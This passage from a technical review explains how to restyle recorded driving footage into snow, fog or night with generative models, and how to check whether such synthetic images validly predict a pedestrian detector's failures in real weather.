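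These experiments removed bad weather, which means filling in details that the camera barely recorded. Adding snow to a clear photograph should risk altering fewer details, but it requires deciding where the snow lies and what it covers.

### Re-rendering a recorded drive

The shuttle's software processes a stream of images and may combine detections from several of them. If an editor restyles each frame separately, a worker's coat can change from frame to frame and snow can shift position on the road. Video models avoid much of this by generating many frames together. Driving world models are video models that have learned from recorded drives how traffic scenes develop. Some can also re-render a recorded drive in different weather or light.

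Waymo (2026) adapted its World Model from Genie 3, a general model by Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D scenes. Engineers can change the time of day or the weather with a text prompt, and can alter the road layout and other road users separately. The model can also convert a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. It produces laser-scanner data as well as camera images, which would be useful for simulating fog and spray, which degrade both kinds of data. But Waymo's announcement contains only examples, such as light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and no measurements of how well objects stay in place.

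The British company Wayve has developed a similar series of models. In *GAIA-2* (2025), Russell, Hu and colleagues describe a model that generates video for several camera views at once and can re-simulate existing scenes. Its inputs include the car's motion, other road users, the surroundings and the road. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that the results of simulated tests with its successor, GAIA-3, closely matched those of real driving, and Wayve is working with the University of Warwick to validate the use of such models. *BirdDreams* (2026) cites a GAIA-4.

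*RealWeather* gives more detail about how to train such a model. The ideal training data would be pairs of videos that show the same traffic in clear weather and in snow, but nobody can record those. Ning and colleagues built the missing halves in stages:

1. They took real drives in rain, snow and fog. An image editor turned the first frame of each clip into a clear day, and a guided video model spread that look over the rest of the two-second clip.
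2. They trained their model to turn these artificial clear clips into the real bad-weather ones. The weather that it learned to produce was therefore always real.
3. The artificial clips lacked the glare and motion blur of real clear-day footage. So they used the new model to add bad weather to real clear drives, and trained it to recover the originals.
4. The model could now remove weather more realistically. They used it to make better clear versions of the bad-weather drives, and trained it on these pairs.

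The training runs in both directions, as in CycleGAN, but here the model always learns to match a real video frame by frame. It should therefore be less likely to delete a pedestrian who appears in the target video. It also receives the original video as input, instead of edges or depth alone, so it keeps more of the colours and textures.

Some objects still changed shape, so Ning and colleagues added a reward for preserving them. A segmentation network marked lanes, pedestrians and vehicles in the original and generated videos, and the reward was the overlap between the marked areas, from 0 to 1. This raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69. The remaining mismatch is large, although some of it may come from the segmentation network. More importantly, they calculated the reward on videos generated without a weather prompt, because snow and fog would have hidden objects from the segmentation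 network. The reward therefore trained the model to keep objects in place mainly when the weather stayed the same.

The researchers then converted 100 clear videos to fog, rain and snow with their own model and five others. A vision-language model rated the realism of the results from 1 to 5. The comparison also measured frame consistency, which should be high, and structural change, which is how much the layout differs from the original and should be low.

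| Method | Realism | Structural change | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealWeather | 4.99 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| AutoAWG, with geometric guides | 4.82 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| IntrinsicWeather, trained on simulated pairs | 4.68 | 0.04 | not measured |
| Cosmos-Transfer2.5, with geometric guides | 4.16 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| WeatherEdit, with simulated particles in 3D | 3.63 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Wan2.1-VACE, a general video editor | 2.24 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

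The general editor changed the structure least, but its low realism score suggests that it also added little convincing weather. A low figure for structural change is therefore weak evidence of a good edit by itself. A realism score of 4.99 also doesn't guarantee that the labels still fit, because a video can look natural with a pedestrian missing.

RealWeather adds effects that simpler methods omit, such as tyre splashes, reflections on wet roads and drops that a wiper clears away. Some of these depend on the camera. A wiper would be an error if the shuttle's camera has no windscreen in front of it. The prompt sets the type and strength of the weather, but not where snow or puddles lie. Methods that simulate particles in 3D control intensity more directly, which is useful for a specification with measured grades, but Ning and colleagues found that the weather these methods produce looks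 less natural.

RealWeather is fast enough to produce a test set. It generates about 2.5 frames a second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors, so it would take four hours to process an hour of the shuttle's footage at ten images a second.

### Which method suits which entry

A video model that takes the recorded drive as input is the best choice for adding snow, fog or darkness to a whole scene, if the team can get access to one. An image editor is a reasonable substitute for single images. Adaptive instance normalisation is still useful for quick, repeatable changes of colour and contrast.

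Some entries on the shuttle's list need none of these methods. Ordinary image software can imitate a patch of salt on the lens by blurring a chosen area and leaving every other pixel unchanged. The team then knows exactly where the patch is and how strong the blur is, which a text prompt cannot ensure.

In the table below, the ratings for layout and small objects are judgements based on how each method works and on its published failures. The times were measured on different processors and image sizes, so they allow only a rough comparison of speed.

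| Method | Control over the look | Fidelity of layout | Small, distant objects | Consistency between frames | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation (2015) | One style picture and a weight | Falls as the style weight rises | Poor | None built in | 47 s per image |
| Adaptive instance normalisation (2017) | One style picture, a strength setting and region masks | Good at low strength | Poor | None built in, may flicker | 0.07 s per image |
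| CycleGAN (2017) | Only through the choice of the two collections | Good for outlines, but can add or remove objects | Poor | None built in | New training for each condition, then one pass per image |
| Diffusion model with a guide or the photograph itself | Text prompt | Good for what the guide contains, uncertain for the rest | Often altered | None if it restyles each image separately | 2 to 90 s per image for the editors that Jadon and colleagues timed |
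| Driving world model that takes the video as input | Text prompt, but not the exact place of snow or puddles | Good, with some changes of shape | Better than with geometric guides alone | Good | 0.4 s per frame on eight processors |

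## Running a robustness test on restyled images

Suppose the shuttle's developers have a video model that can add snow, fog or darkness to their recordings. They can run the detector on the original images and on the snowy versions, then compare the results to find out how many more pedestrians it misses in snow.

### The steps and the measures

For the shuttle, the test would run as follows:

1. Take labelled images from drives that the developers kept out of training.
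2. Pick the entries on the experts' list that change only the look of a scene, such as snowfall or dusk, and turn each into a style.
3. Render every original in each style at several strengths, and once with no change of style, as a control for damage by the generator.
4. Have people look for missing, added or altered pedestrians. They should not know what the detector found, or they may blame the generator for the detector's mistakes. If a restyled image fails this check, its original leaves the comparison too.
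5. Run the same detector, with the same settings, on the originals and the restyled images.
6. Compare each restyled image with its own original.

Here is an invented result for 400 labelled pedestrians:

| Version | Missed | Miss rate | Missed only here | Missed only in the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 5% | – | – |
| Control, no snow | 24 | 6% | 6 | 2 |
| Light snow | 32 | 8% | 16 | 4 |
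| Moderate snow | 52 | 13% | 40 | 8 |
| Heavy snow | 96 | 24% | 84 | 8 |

The drop in accuracy is the difference between two miss rates. In moderate snow it is 13% − 5%, or 8 percentage points. The control lost 1 point without any snow, so the snow probably accounts for the other 7.

The share of changed outputs is the fraction of pedestrians that the detector found in only one of the two images. In moderate snow it is (40 + 8) / 400, or 12%. This is larger than the drop, which subtracts the 8 pedestrians found only in the snow from the 40 newly missed. If the developers count changed images instead of pedestrians, they also need a tolerance so that a box that moves by one pixel does not count as a change.

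The developers can also find the strength at which performance crosses a preset limit. With a limit of 10% missed pedestrians, the detector passes in light snow and fails in moderate snow. The true miss rate in light snow could still be above the limit, because the 95% interval for 32 misses among 400 independent pedestrians runs from 5.7% to 11.1%. If the miss rate crosses the limit more than once as the strength increases, the developers should report the lowest crossing.

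### Why the old labels are enough

Software testers often don't know what a program's correct output is. Someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that the sine of −1.3 must be the same number with the opposite sign. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, and checking it is metamorphic testing. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to networks that steer a car, using the rule that the steering angle should stay about the same when the weather in the image changes. For the shuttle, the rule is that snow must not move, add or remove a pedestrian's box.

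If the original image has labels, the developers can apply this rule by comparing both outputs with those labels. If it has none, as with unlabelled footage from the port, they can still compare the two outputs with each other. But this comparison cannot reveal a mistake that the detector makes in both images, so a detector that never returned a box would count as perfectly consistent. In the invented result, the detector missed 52 pedestrians in moderate snow, including 12 that it had also missed in the originals.

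Whether restyling an image changes the correct output depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues tested steering in snow and rain. Baresi, Hu and colleagues excluded both in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024), because a slippery road may call for a different steering angle. Their caution is reasonable for steering but unnecessary for a pedestrian detector, because a slippery road doesn't change where a pedestrian is standing. If the developers later test the shuttle's braking, they will need new limits for snow.

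### Paintings and weather

The best-known test on restyled images comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018). *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* introduced Stylized-ImageNet, made by using adaptive instance normalisation at full strength to give every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting. A restyled cat usually keeps its outline but loses the texture of its fur. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had the right category among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of the restyled ones. After training on restyled images, the same type of network reached 79.0% on them, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects must have survived the restyling.

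Geirhos and colleagues also made 1,280 images in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 22.1%. They concluded that such networks recognise objects mainly by texture.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way instead of testing on images where these cues conflict. They found that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods and architectures reduce this reliance considerably. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. These findings change the explanation for the poor results on repainted photographs, but the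 results still stand.

Developers can therefore use an artistic style to find out what a network relies on. If the shuttle's detector misses 5% of pedestrians in the originals and 60% in repainted versions, it probably depends heavily on surface detail. The team should then prioritize real photographs of situations that alter surfaces, such as unusual fabrics or a coating of snow. But the 60% does not predict the miss rate at the port, because real people don't look painted. To estimate performance in service, the team has to use a style that imitates a condition on the experts' list.

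*DeepRoad* was an early attempt at this. Zhang and colleagues trained a generator to turn sunny motorway images into snowy and rainy ones, then ran three publicly available steering networks on the originals and the restyled images. They counted a prediction as inconsistent if the angle changed by more than a set tolerance:

| Network | Snow, over 10° | Snow, over 40° | Rain, over 10° | Rain, over 40° |
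|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 11,635 | 10,239 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Chauffeur | 4,839 | 653 | 710 | 71 |
| Rwightman | 334 | 14 | 656 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most stable of the three models, although Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above it in the competition that produced them all. Here too, the score on ordinary images was a poor guide to stability, but a stable model doesn't necessarily steer well.

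Autumn's count in rain is the same at both tolerances, so every inconsistent prediction was off by more than 40°. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use earlier images. Another possible explanation is that restyling each frame separately disturbed the movement between successive images, which Autumn calculates before it predicts an angle. If so, many of the failures came from flicker rather than rain, which is another reason to restyle whole clips together.

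*DeepRoad* took its snow from a single 29-minute video and its rain from a single video of just over an hour. The generator may therefore have copied the camera characteristics and surroundings of those videos along with the weather.

### How to scale the strength

Lohn's experiment applied ten kinds of damage at ten levels and is a good model for testing a series of strengths. The maximum levels included a blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, a square patch 150 pixels wide, and random black and white dots on 30% of the pixels. Most kinds of damage ranged from slight but noticeable to severe, while leaving the picture usable to a person.

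The accuracy curves had different shapes. With increasing blur, accuracy fell steadily and then levelled off well above the rate for random guessing. The networks also had different weaknesses. Inception, for example, did badly on brightened and darkened photographs but was comparatively stable against noise. Testing only one kind of damage at one strength could therefore have been misleading about which network was the most robust.

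The choice of scale affects the shape of a curve too. Lohn increased the width of the single patch in equal steps, so at half the maximum width it covered only a quarter of the maximum area. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, which may be due more to how the patch's area grew than to the networks. For the shuttle, a physical scale such as visibility in metres is better than a generator's strength setting, because the operator can compare visibility with the weather forecast.

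Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, set the intensity levels of their image changes by eye. They collected 38 kinds of change from earlier research and used 32 in their experiments. They increased each one until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. This method is quick and guarantees that a person could still interpret the image. But level 3 of fog and level 3 of noise aren't matched on any physical measure, so it's hard to say which of the two a network is more robust to.

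They excluded artistic style transfer because it often looks unrealistic, and CycleGAN because each trained model works only on images like its training images. Most of what remained were simple filters. They tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, and a lane-keeping network that they trained separately for two driving simulators. Each success rate below comes from 50 drives, on ten roads at five strengths:

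| Filter | Pixel labelling (0.66 without a filter) | Lane keeping, Udacity simulator | Lane keeping, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Without a filter, the car completed every drive in both simulators. The snow filter hardly affected pixel labelling but made the car fail in 35 of 50 drives in one simulator and 2 of 50 in the other. Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) made pixel labelling much worse but hardly affected lane keeping. The shuttle's developers therefore can't rely on published results to decide which styles to skip. Averages over all strengths can also be misleading, since the labelling score in fog was 0.67 at the mildest level and 0.29 at the strongest.

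### Restyling the images while the car drives

A test on recorded images counts wrong outputs but doesn't show how those errors affect the driving that follows. If a car steers slightly wrong, the next image shows a different view, and the error may grow or correct itself. Baresi and colleagues tested this feedback by restyling a simulator's images before they reached the driving network, while the simulator continued to calculate the car's movement.

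They listed 52 conditions that should leave the right steering angle unchanged and tested nine of them. The choice depended on how far the restyled images lay from the training data, which they measured by how badly a network trained to reproduce the training images reproduced the restyled ones. Four lane-keeping networks drove in each condition with three restyling methods, which makes 108 simulations. The car left its lane or hit something 600 times:

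| Distance from the training data | Conditions | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Sunny, summer, afternoon | 69 |
| Medium | Autumn, desert, winter | 168 |
| Far | Dust storm, forest, night | 363 |

The failures increase with distance, as one would expect, but dividing them by restyling method gives a less comfortable result:

| Method | Images rejected by an automatic check | Failures |
|---|---|---|
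| Edit the whole image by written instruction | 48% | 411 |
| Repaint everything except the road | under 1% | 97 |
| Repaint everything except the road, then refine the whole image | 12% | 92 |

More than two thirds of the failures came from editing by instruction. People rated this method's images the least realistic, and the images were also the furthest from the training data on average. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. A test may find many failures simply because its generator makes unrealistic images, so the number of failures is a poor basis for choosing a generator.

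The automatic check compared the road area in the original and restyled images and rejected a restyled image if the match scored below 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. People reached a clear verdict on 87 pairs of images. The check had accepted 51 of these, but 3 of them showed a different road. Baresi and colleagues report this as 3% of all 87 pairs, but it is 6% of the accepted images. If 6% of the shuttle's restyled images lacked a pedestrian, this alone could raise the miss rate from 5% to about 11%, so people should also check the images.

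In a second simulator, the researchers tested a system called InterFuser in city traffic. It made no serious mistakes with the original images, but with the restyled ones it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. InterFuser also uses a laser scanner, whose data the researchers left unchanged. A similar test of the shuttle would be too lenient for fog or spray, because the camera images would show bad weather while the laser data would still show clear air.

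A world model could in principle replace both the simulator and the restyling. Early studies found a close match between Wayve's simulated tests and real driving, which is encouraging. Baresi and colleagues were more sceptical in 2024, arguing that models which learn physics from recordings can't reliably simulate collisions because the recordings contain hardly any. This objection matters less when a model only re-renders a recorded drive, since all the movement comes from the recording. However, a recorded drive doesn't change if the shuttle brakes, so re-rendering can test the pedestrian detector but not the whole vehicle.

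### Searching for the worst images

Instead of restyling a fixed set of images, developers can let an algorithm search for scenes on which the network fails. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, present such a method, called DESIGNATE. It works in a loop:

1. The search algorithm chooses a position and direction for a car in a simulated city.
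2. The simulator produces a map that assigns every pixel to a class, such as road or car.
3. A generator turns this map into a realistic street image, and the map serves as the label.
4. The network under test labels the image, and the algorithm calculates how well the result matches the map for cars.
5. The algorithm keeps scenes that have a low score and differ from those already found, then varies them to create new ones.

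The median score for cars was 0.77 with this search and 0.85 for randomly chosen scenes. In at least a quarter of the images the search found, the network didn't label a single car pixel correctly. Because the algorithm deliberately looked for bad cases, these figures are not failure rates for ordinary driving. The shuttle's developers could use such a search to find new entries for their list, then measure the miss rate for each entry on images they choose independently of the detector.

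In the same study, a generator caused false failures. For comparison, Attaoui and colleagues ran TACTIC, an earlier method that changes the weather in real street photographs. On TACTIC's images of rain and daytime snow, the network's median score for cars was 0.10. When they looked at the images, they found that the cars had disappeared, so anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the network could not cope with rain.

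To avoid this in their own method, they discarded an image if the network did much better on the simulator's version of the scene than on the realistic one, since the gap suggested that the generator had lost a car. In a test of appearance, this rule could discard the kind of failure that the shuttle's developers want to find, because the network's score would also fall if the car were still there but its new look confused the network.

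DESIGNATE needs correct labels from the simulator. In *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), Attaoui and Pastore tried to do without them. Their method, ORBIT, searches for signs of trouble in the network's own behaviour. They tested it on a network that labels rocks, sand and soil in images of Mars, using simulated scenes whose labels they knew but withheld from ORBIT's search. A lower score means that the search found worse failures:

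| What the search looked for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Different results for an image and its mirror image | 0.44 |
| Different results after adding noise | 0.48 |
| Internal signals unlike those for training images | 0.50 |
| Results that vary when random parts of the network are off | 0.63 |
| Actual errors, using the labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 |
| Nothing (random scenes) | 0.64 |

Comparing mirror images worked about as well as using the labels. Attaoui and Pastore had first given the network extra training on mirrored images, because the mirroring itself might otherwise have caused errors. The last of ORBIT's four signals, a common measure of a network's uncertainty, was hardly better than choosing scenes at random.

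The shuttle's team could use the mirror test on hours of unlabelled port footage and label only the images where the detector's results on the original and mirrored versions disagree. This would find difficult images with little labelling. But it won't find a worker whom the detector misses in both versions, so it can't replace the random sample of footage that people check.

### What restyling cannot test

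Restyling keeps the same objects in a scene, so it can't test the detector on new ones. If the developers add a forklift or a worker to an image, they also have to add the label. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, automated this by changing the image and label together. Their software can insert a car or pedestrian from one labelled photograph into another with similar surroundings, perspective and lighting. They made 150,000 test images this way for five perception systems. Labelling a street scene pixel by pixel can take more than 90 minutes, so the software saves a lot of time. But it can only insert objects that have already been photographed and labelled, and existing collections may not include the port's survival suits.

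Restyling also can't add new behaviour, so everyone moves as they did on the day of the recording. In a real snowstorm, people pull up their hoods, lean into the wind and walk in the road where the pavement is icy. A drive recorded on a mild, dry day and restyled as a blizzard shows people strolling in light jackets. Even if the snow looks perfect, the test measures only the effect of the snow, and the detector may do worse with people in a real snowstorm.

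Sensor faults need a different test too. A camera may freeze and deliver the same image for two seconds, or lose every third frame. Developers can imitate both faults without a generator by repeating or deleting frames in a recording. But they can't require the output to stay the same, because the system should signal a fault when the camera freezes.

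## Checking whether restyled images predict failures on real ones

If the detector misses 18% of pedestrians in generated snow, the shuttle's operator wants to know whether it would miss about as many in real snow. The figure could be misleading for three reasons. The generator may have erased a pedestrian, which makes the label wrong. The generated snow may look unrealistic. Or the detector may react to a feature found only in generated images. Each problem needs its own check, because an image can have correct labels and look realistic but still be a poor predictor of the detector's performance in real snow.

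### Is the label still right?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five programs that generate images until a classifier gives a wrong answer. The images showed handwritten digits, house numbers or everyday objects, and 220 people said what they saw in them. Most of the images were valid, meaning they showed something the classifier is meant to recognise. Two automatic checks accepted 84% of the images on average. Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid images, as only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit. People accepted 90% of the house numbers from one program, Sinvad, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the 5 that the test expected. For the rest, the classifier may have been right when the test counted an error.

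These programs search for errors, so they tend to collect images that no longer match their original labels. Restyling a fixed set of photographs should produce fewer such images, but those it does produce will still end up among the failures.

The two automatic checks used autoencoders trained on the classifier's training data and rejected any image that the autoencoder could not rebuild well. The checks agreed with people 78% of the time, but one rejected 60 of 75 digits that people could read after one generator had altered them, mostly because the background was no longer plain black. Both checks accepted every image meant to show everyday objects, including some in which people saw no real object. A similar check trained on images from the shuttle's clear days might reject snowy images just because they show snow.

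It is better to compare the objects that matter, as Baresi and colleagues did with the road area. For pedestrians in snow, however, that comparison depends on a second network finding the pedestrian. If that network misses the pedestrian, the check discards the image, and the test loses one of its hardest cases. The team can use the check to choose which images people review first, but people should decide which ones to discard.

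Reviewers who have seen the original image know where the pedestrian should be and may see a person in a grey smudge. They should count the people in the restyled image before they see the original, then compare the two. Even so, they will sometimes disagree. Riccio and Tonella's pairs of reviewers agreed on only 68 to 76% of the house-number images, which are small and blurry, much like images of distant pedestrians.

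The team also needs a rule for pedestrians whom nobody can find in the restyled image. If fog hides everything at that distance, the team keeps the label and grades the pedestrian "hidden". If the wall behind the pedestrian's position is still clearly visible, the generator has removed the person, and the team must discard the image.

### Does the image look like the real condition?

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, added fog, rain, snow and darkness to 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC. They used two libraries of simple filters and four generative image editors. Three vision-language models then accepted or rejected each edited image. The best editor's images passed about 3.6 times as often as the best filter library's. Fog was the easiest condition to imitate and night was among the hardest.

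The jury also judged real photographs, and accepted only 93.3% of those taken in rain. The leading editors matched or beat the real photographs in most conditions. A generated image can't be more real than a photograph, so the jury probably favored images that look typical. Light rain may hardly show in a photograph, whereas an editor asked for heavy rain adds streaks and puddles. The comparison is also uneven, since the jury saw each generated image next to its original but each real one alone. Ruck and colleagues did not run a perception model on the images, so their results can't show whether a realistic image is also a good test.

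Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, calculated how closely 13 common image quality measures tracked the errors of a vehicle detector and a lane-keeping network. They used two kinds of generator to make simulator images look real, and saved each generator at three stages of training. They then ran both networks on the generated images and on real images of the same scenes.

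One of these measures, structural similarity, compares brightness, contrast and local patterns in two images. Greater similarity to the real image should mean fewer errors. It did in lane keeping, but only weakly (correlations of −0.03 to −0.39, depending on the generator). In vehicle detection, the correlation was near zero for one kind of generator, and for the other, greater similarity went with more errors (0.18 to 0.26). Measures that compare whole collections of images did better, but with only six collections per task, those correlations are very uncertain.

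A likely reason is that most quality measures cover the whole image, while a detector's error may depend on a small part of it. A pedestrian 24 pixels tall and 10 wide takes up about 0.01% of a two-megapixel image, so a generator could ruin every such pedestrian and hardly change the score. Getting the colour of the sky wrong would lower the score but may not affect the detector.

Only one measure worked consistently in both tasks. It was the difference between the areas that a segmentation network marked as a single class, vehicles or road, in the two versions of an image. Its correlation with the networks' errors was 0.15 to 0.57 for vehicles and 0.31 to 0.44 for lanes. Even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in errors (0.57² = 0.32), so the measure can help sort images but cannot replace a test on real ones.

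### Does the model fail as it would on real images?

The most direct check is to test many models on both generated and real images and see whether the scores agree. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, did this with 40 networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained only on the mostly clear scenes of Cityscapes. They used a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, to generate a new street scene from each class map in Cityscapes' validation set, with a prompt such as "in snow". They had adapted the model using only Cityscapes images, with none from the real test sets, which were ACDC and, for a change of country, a collection of Indian street scenes.

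They compared the scores using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the models' points all lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
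| TSIT, an older generator trained on real bad-weather images | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Fog simulator based on physics | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

A developer could instead rank the models by their ordinary Cityscapes scores. In fog, those scores correlated at 0.78 with the results on real images, so the images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not improve the prediction. At night, scores on the generated images had more than twice the correlation of the ordinary scores. The generated images were therefore most useful where conditions differed most from the training data. About 500 of them were enough for a stable result.

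These figures are averages over all classes. For people alone, the correlation was 0.72 at night, 0.69 in snow, 0.56 in fog and 0.52 in rain. The shuttle's team cares mainly about people, so it should expect the generated images to be less reliable than the table suggests.

The same experiment is a good test of the Fréchet inception distance, a popular realism score that compares the typical features of two image collections. A lower value means that they are more alike. TSIT's night images were further from real night images (254) than the untouched clear-day photographs were (237), yet they predicted the models' results at night almost as well as the best generator's images did. In fog, Stable Diffusion's images were closer to the real ones than the simulator's were (163 compared with 183) but predicted the results less well. A team that chose its generator by this score would have rejected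 TSIT and, for fog, picked Stable Diffusion over the simulator.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, asked a similar question about the 15 standard distortions from ImageNet-C. These are not style transfer. Each one applies a fixed formula, such as laying white flakes over the picture, with no model of what a snowy street looks like. The researchers applied them to Cityscapes at the third of five strengths and compared the scores of many segmentation networks with their scores on ACDC:

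| Distortion | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The snow filter predicted results in real snow very well, although filtered and real snow look quite different to a person. The fog filter predicted results in real fog poorly, and a frost filter, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted them better. Brightness was an odd choice for comparison with night, since the standard version makes images brighter. An effect's name and appearance are evidently poor guides to what it predicts.

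The fog result also depends on which networks are tested. Loiseau and colleagues tried the same kind of fog filter on their 40 networks and found a correlation of 0.70, twice as high. A generator that has worked for one group of models may therefore fail for another, and the shuttle's detector may not resemble any of the models tested. Detectors have also been studied less than segmentation. The larger benchmark *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), from the same group as Agnihotri's study, covers 61 object detectors but tests them only on artificial distortions, with no real bad weather for comparison.

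### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Agnihotri and colleagues recommend the distortions only "for relative analysis", and Loiseau and colleagues suggest using generated images early on to weed out weak prototypes. Both uses require only the right order. A safety case has to compare one detector's miss rate with a limit, and a high correlation can't guarantee that the rate is right. Take three invented detectors:

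| Detector | Missed in generated snow | Missed in real snow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 14% |
| B | 9% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 26% |

The correlation is exactly 1, because each real miss rate is twice the generated one plus two percentage points. With a miss-rate limit of 15%, all three detectors pass in generated snow, but only A passes in real snow. The team could convert one rate into the other if it knew this formula, but to work it out, it would need several detectors and enough real snow images to test them all.

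### The right answer for a different reason

Even if the miss rates on generated and real images are both 18%, the detector may be using different parts of the image in each set. Suppose the generator gives everyone a sharp dark outline against the snow. The detector could rely on that outline in generated images and on people's legs in real ones. The miss rates might then match on one quay but differ on another where deep snow hides people's legs.

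Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure this. They trained ten diffusion generators to produce computer-graphics versions of real street scenes, and used each to make 96 pairs of real and generated images. They tested three perception models, which predicted steering angle, drivable area and lane lines.

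For each image, an algorithm searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The changed areas formed a map of the evidence behind the output. The researchers compared the maps for the real and generated images and checked whether the maps were more alike when the outputs agreed.

Agreement between outputs correlated only weakly with the distance between the maps, whereas a good guide to the evidence would show a strongly negative correlation. The correlation was −0.14 for the drivable area, −0.09 for lane lines and +0.22 for steering, where closer agreement went with slightly larger differences in evidence. Of 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) matched well in appearance and output but poorly in evidence. About 13.5% would have done so if the two kinds of match were unrelated.

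These weak correlations could also mean the maps are mostly noise. To rule this out, Safaei and colleagues trained two copies of the steering model. One learned to read the steering angle from a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and the other kept using the road. The two copies matched the original model's outputs equally well, but the first copy's map was concentrated on the patch and was 2.1 times as far from the original model's map as the second copy's was. The method can therefore detect a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reason, at least for steering. A similar control failed for the other two models.

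The method has other weaknesses. A second way of drawing the maps gave similar distances for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but almost unrelated ones for steering and lane lines (0.13 and 0.11). The main test covered only three scenes, and three of the ten generators produced visibly bad images, although the correlations stayed weak when those three were left out. The experiment changed photographs into computer graphics rather than clear days into snow. It gives good reason to think that matching outputs don't prove the system relied on the same evidence, but it can't show how often the problem would occur with the shuttle's snow.

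Safaei and colleagues propose distrusting a generated image when the difference between the maps is large, but not taking a small difference as proof that the image is reliable. The shuttle's team can make a simpler check without maps by comparing which pedestrians the detector misses in generated and real images. If it misses mainly distant people in generated snow but mainly nearby people in pale coats in real snow, the generated images are testing the wrong weakness, even if the total number of misses is the same.

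### Measuring the damage done by the generator

A generator leaves its own traces in an image, whatever the style. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) compared 1,712 real photographs, each with an image generated from its caption. The generated images looked more polished, with cleaner low light and less of a documentary look. Restyled images start from a photograph and may change less, but a similar polish would remove the grain that the shuttle's camera produces at night. The detector might then do better on restyled night images than on real ones, which would make the test too easy.

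The robustness test already includes an own-style control for such effects, in which the generator restyles each clear-day image as a clear day. Loiseau and colleagues used a similar control when they painted unfamiliar objects into street scenes. They also painted in cars, which the networks had been trained to recognize. The networks responded to the painted cars much as they did to real ones, so the painting itself did not make the unfamiliar objects stand out.

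Suppose the shuttle's team tries a new generator on 400 labelled pedestrians, after removing any image that fails the label review:

| Version | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, clear day | 20 | 5% |
| Restyled as a clear day | 32 | 8% |
| Restyled as snow | 72 | 18% |

The miss rate rises by 13 percentage points in the snow style. The generator alone accounts for 3 of them, which leaves about 10 for the snow if the two effects add. Adding those 10 points to the original 5% gives an estimated miss rate of 15% for snow without generator damage.

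The effects of the snow and the generator's blurring may not add. If the generator blurs only distant people whom the snow would hide anyway, the snow alone would cause all 13 points. If a slightly blurred person is still visible on a clear day but disappears in snow, the two effects reinforce each other and the snow alone causes fewer than 10. The control may also be too mild, since a generator that has to turn a clear day into a clear day can leave most of the picture unchanged. Making it repaint more, for instance by asking for different clouds and shadows, makes the comparison fairer.

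### Comparing with real images and rejecting a style

The 10 points are still a prediction about real snow, so the team needs real photographs of the same situation from the list, at the same grade of severity. It also needs reference images from the same places without snow, because the port differs from the training city in other ways. Suppose the detector misses 14 of 200 pedestrians (7%) at the port without snow and 38 of another 200 (19%) with it. Real snow adds 12 percentage points to the miss rate, compared with 10 for the generated snow.

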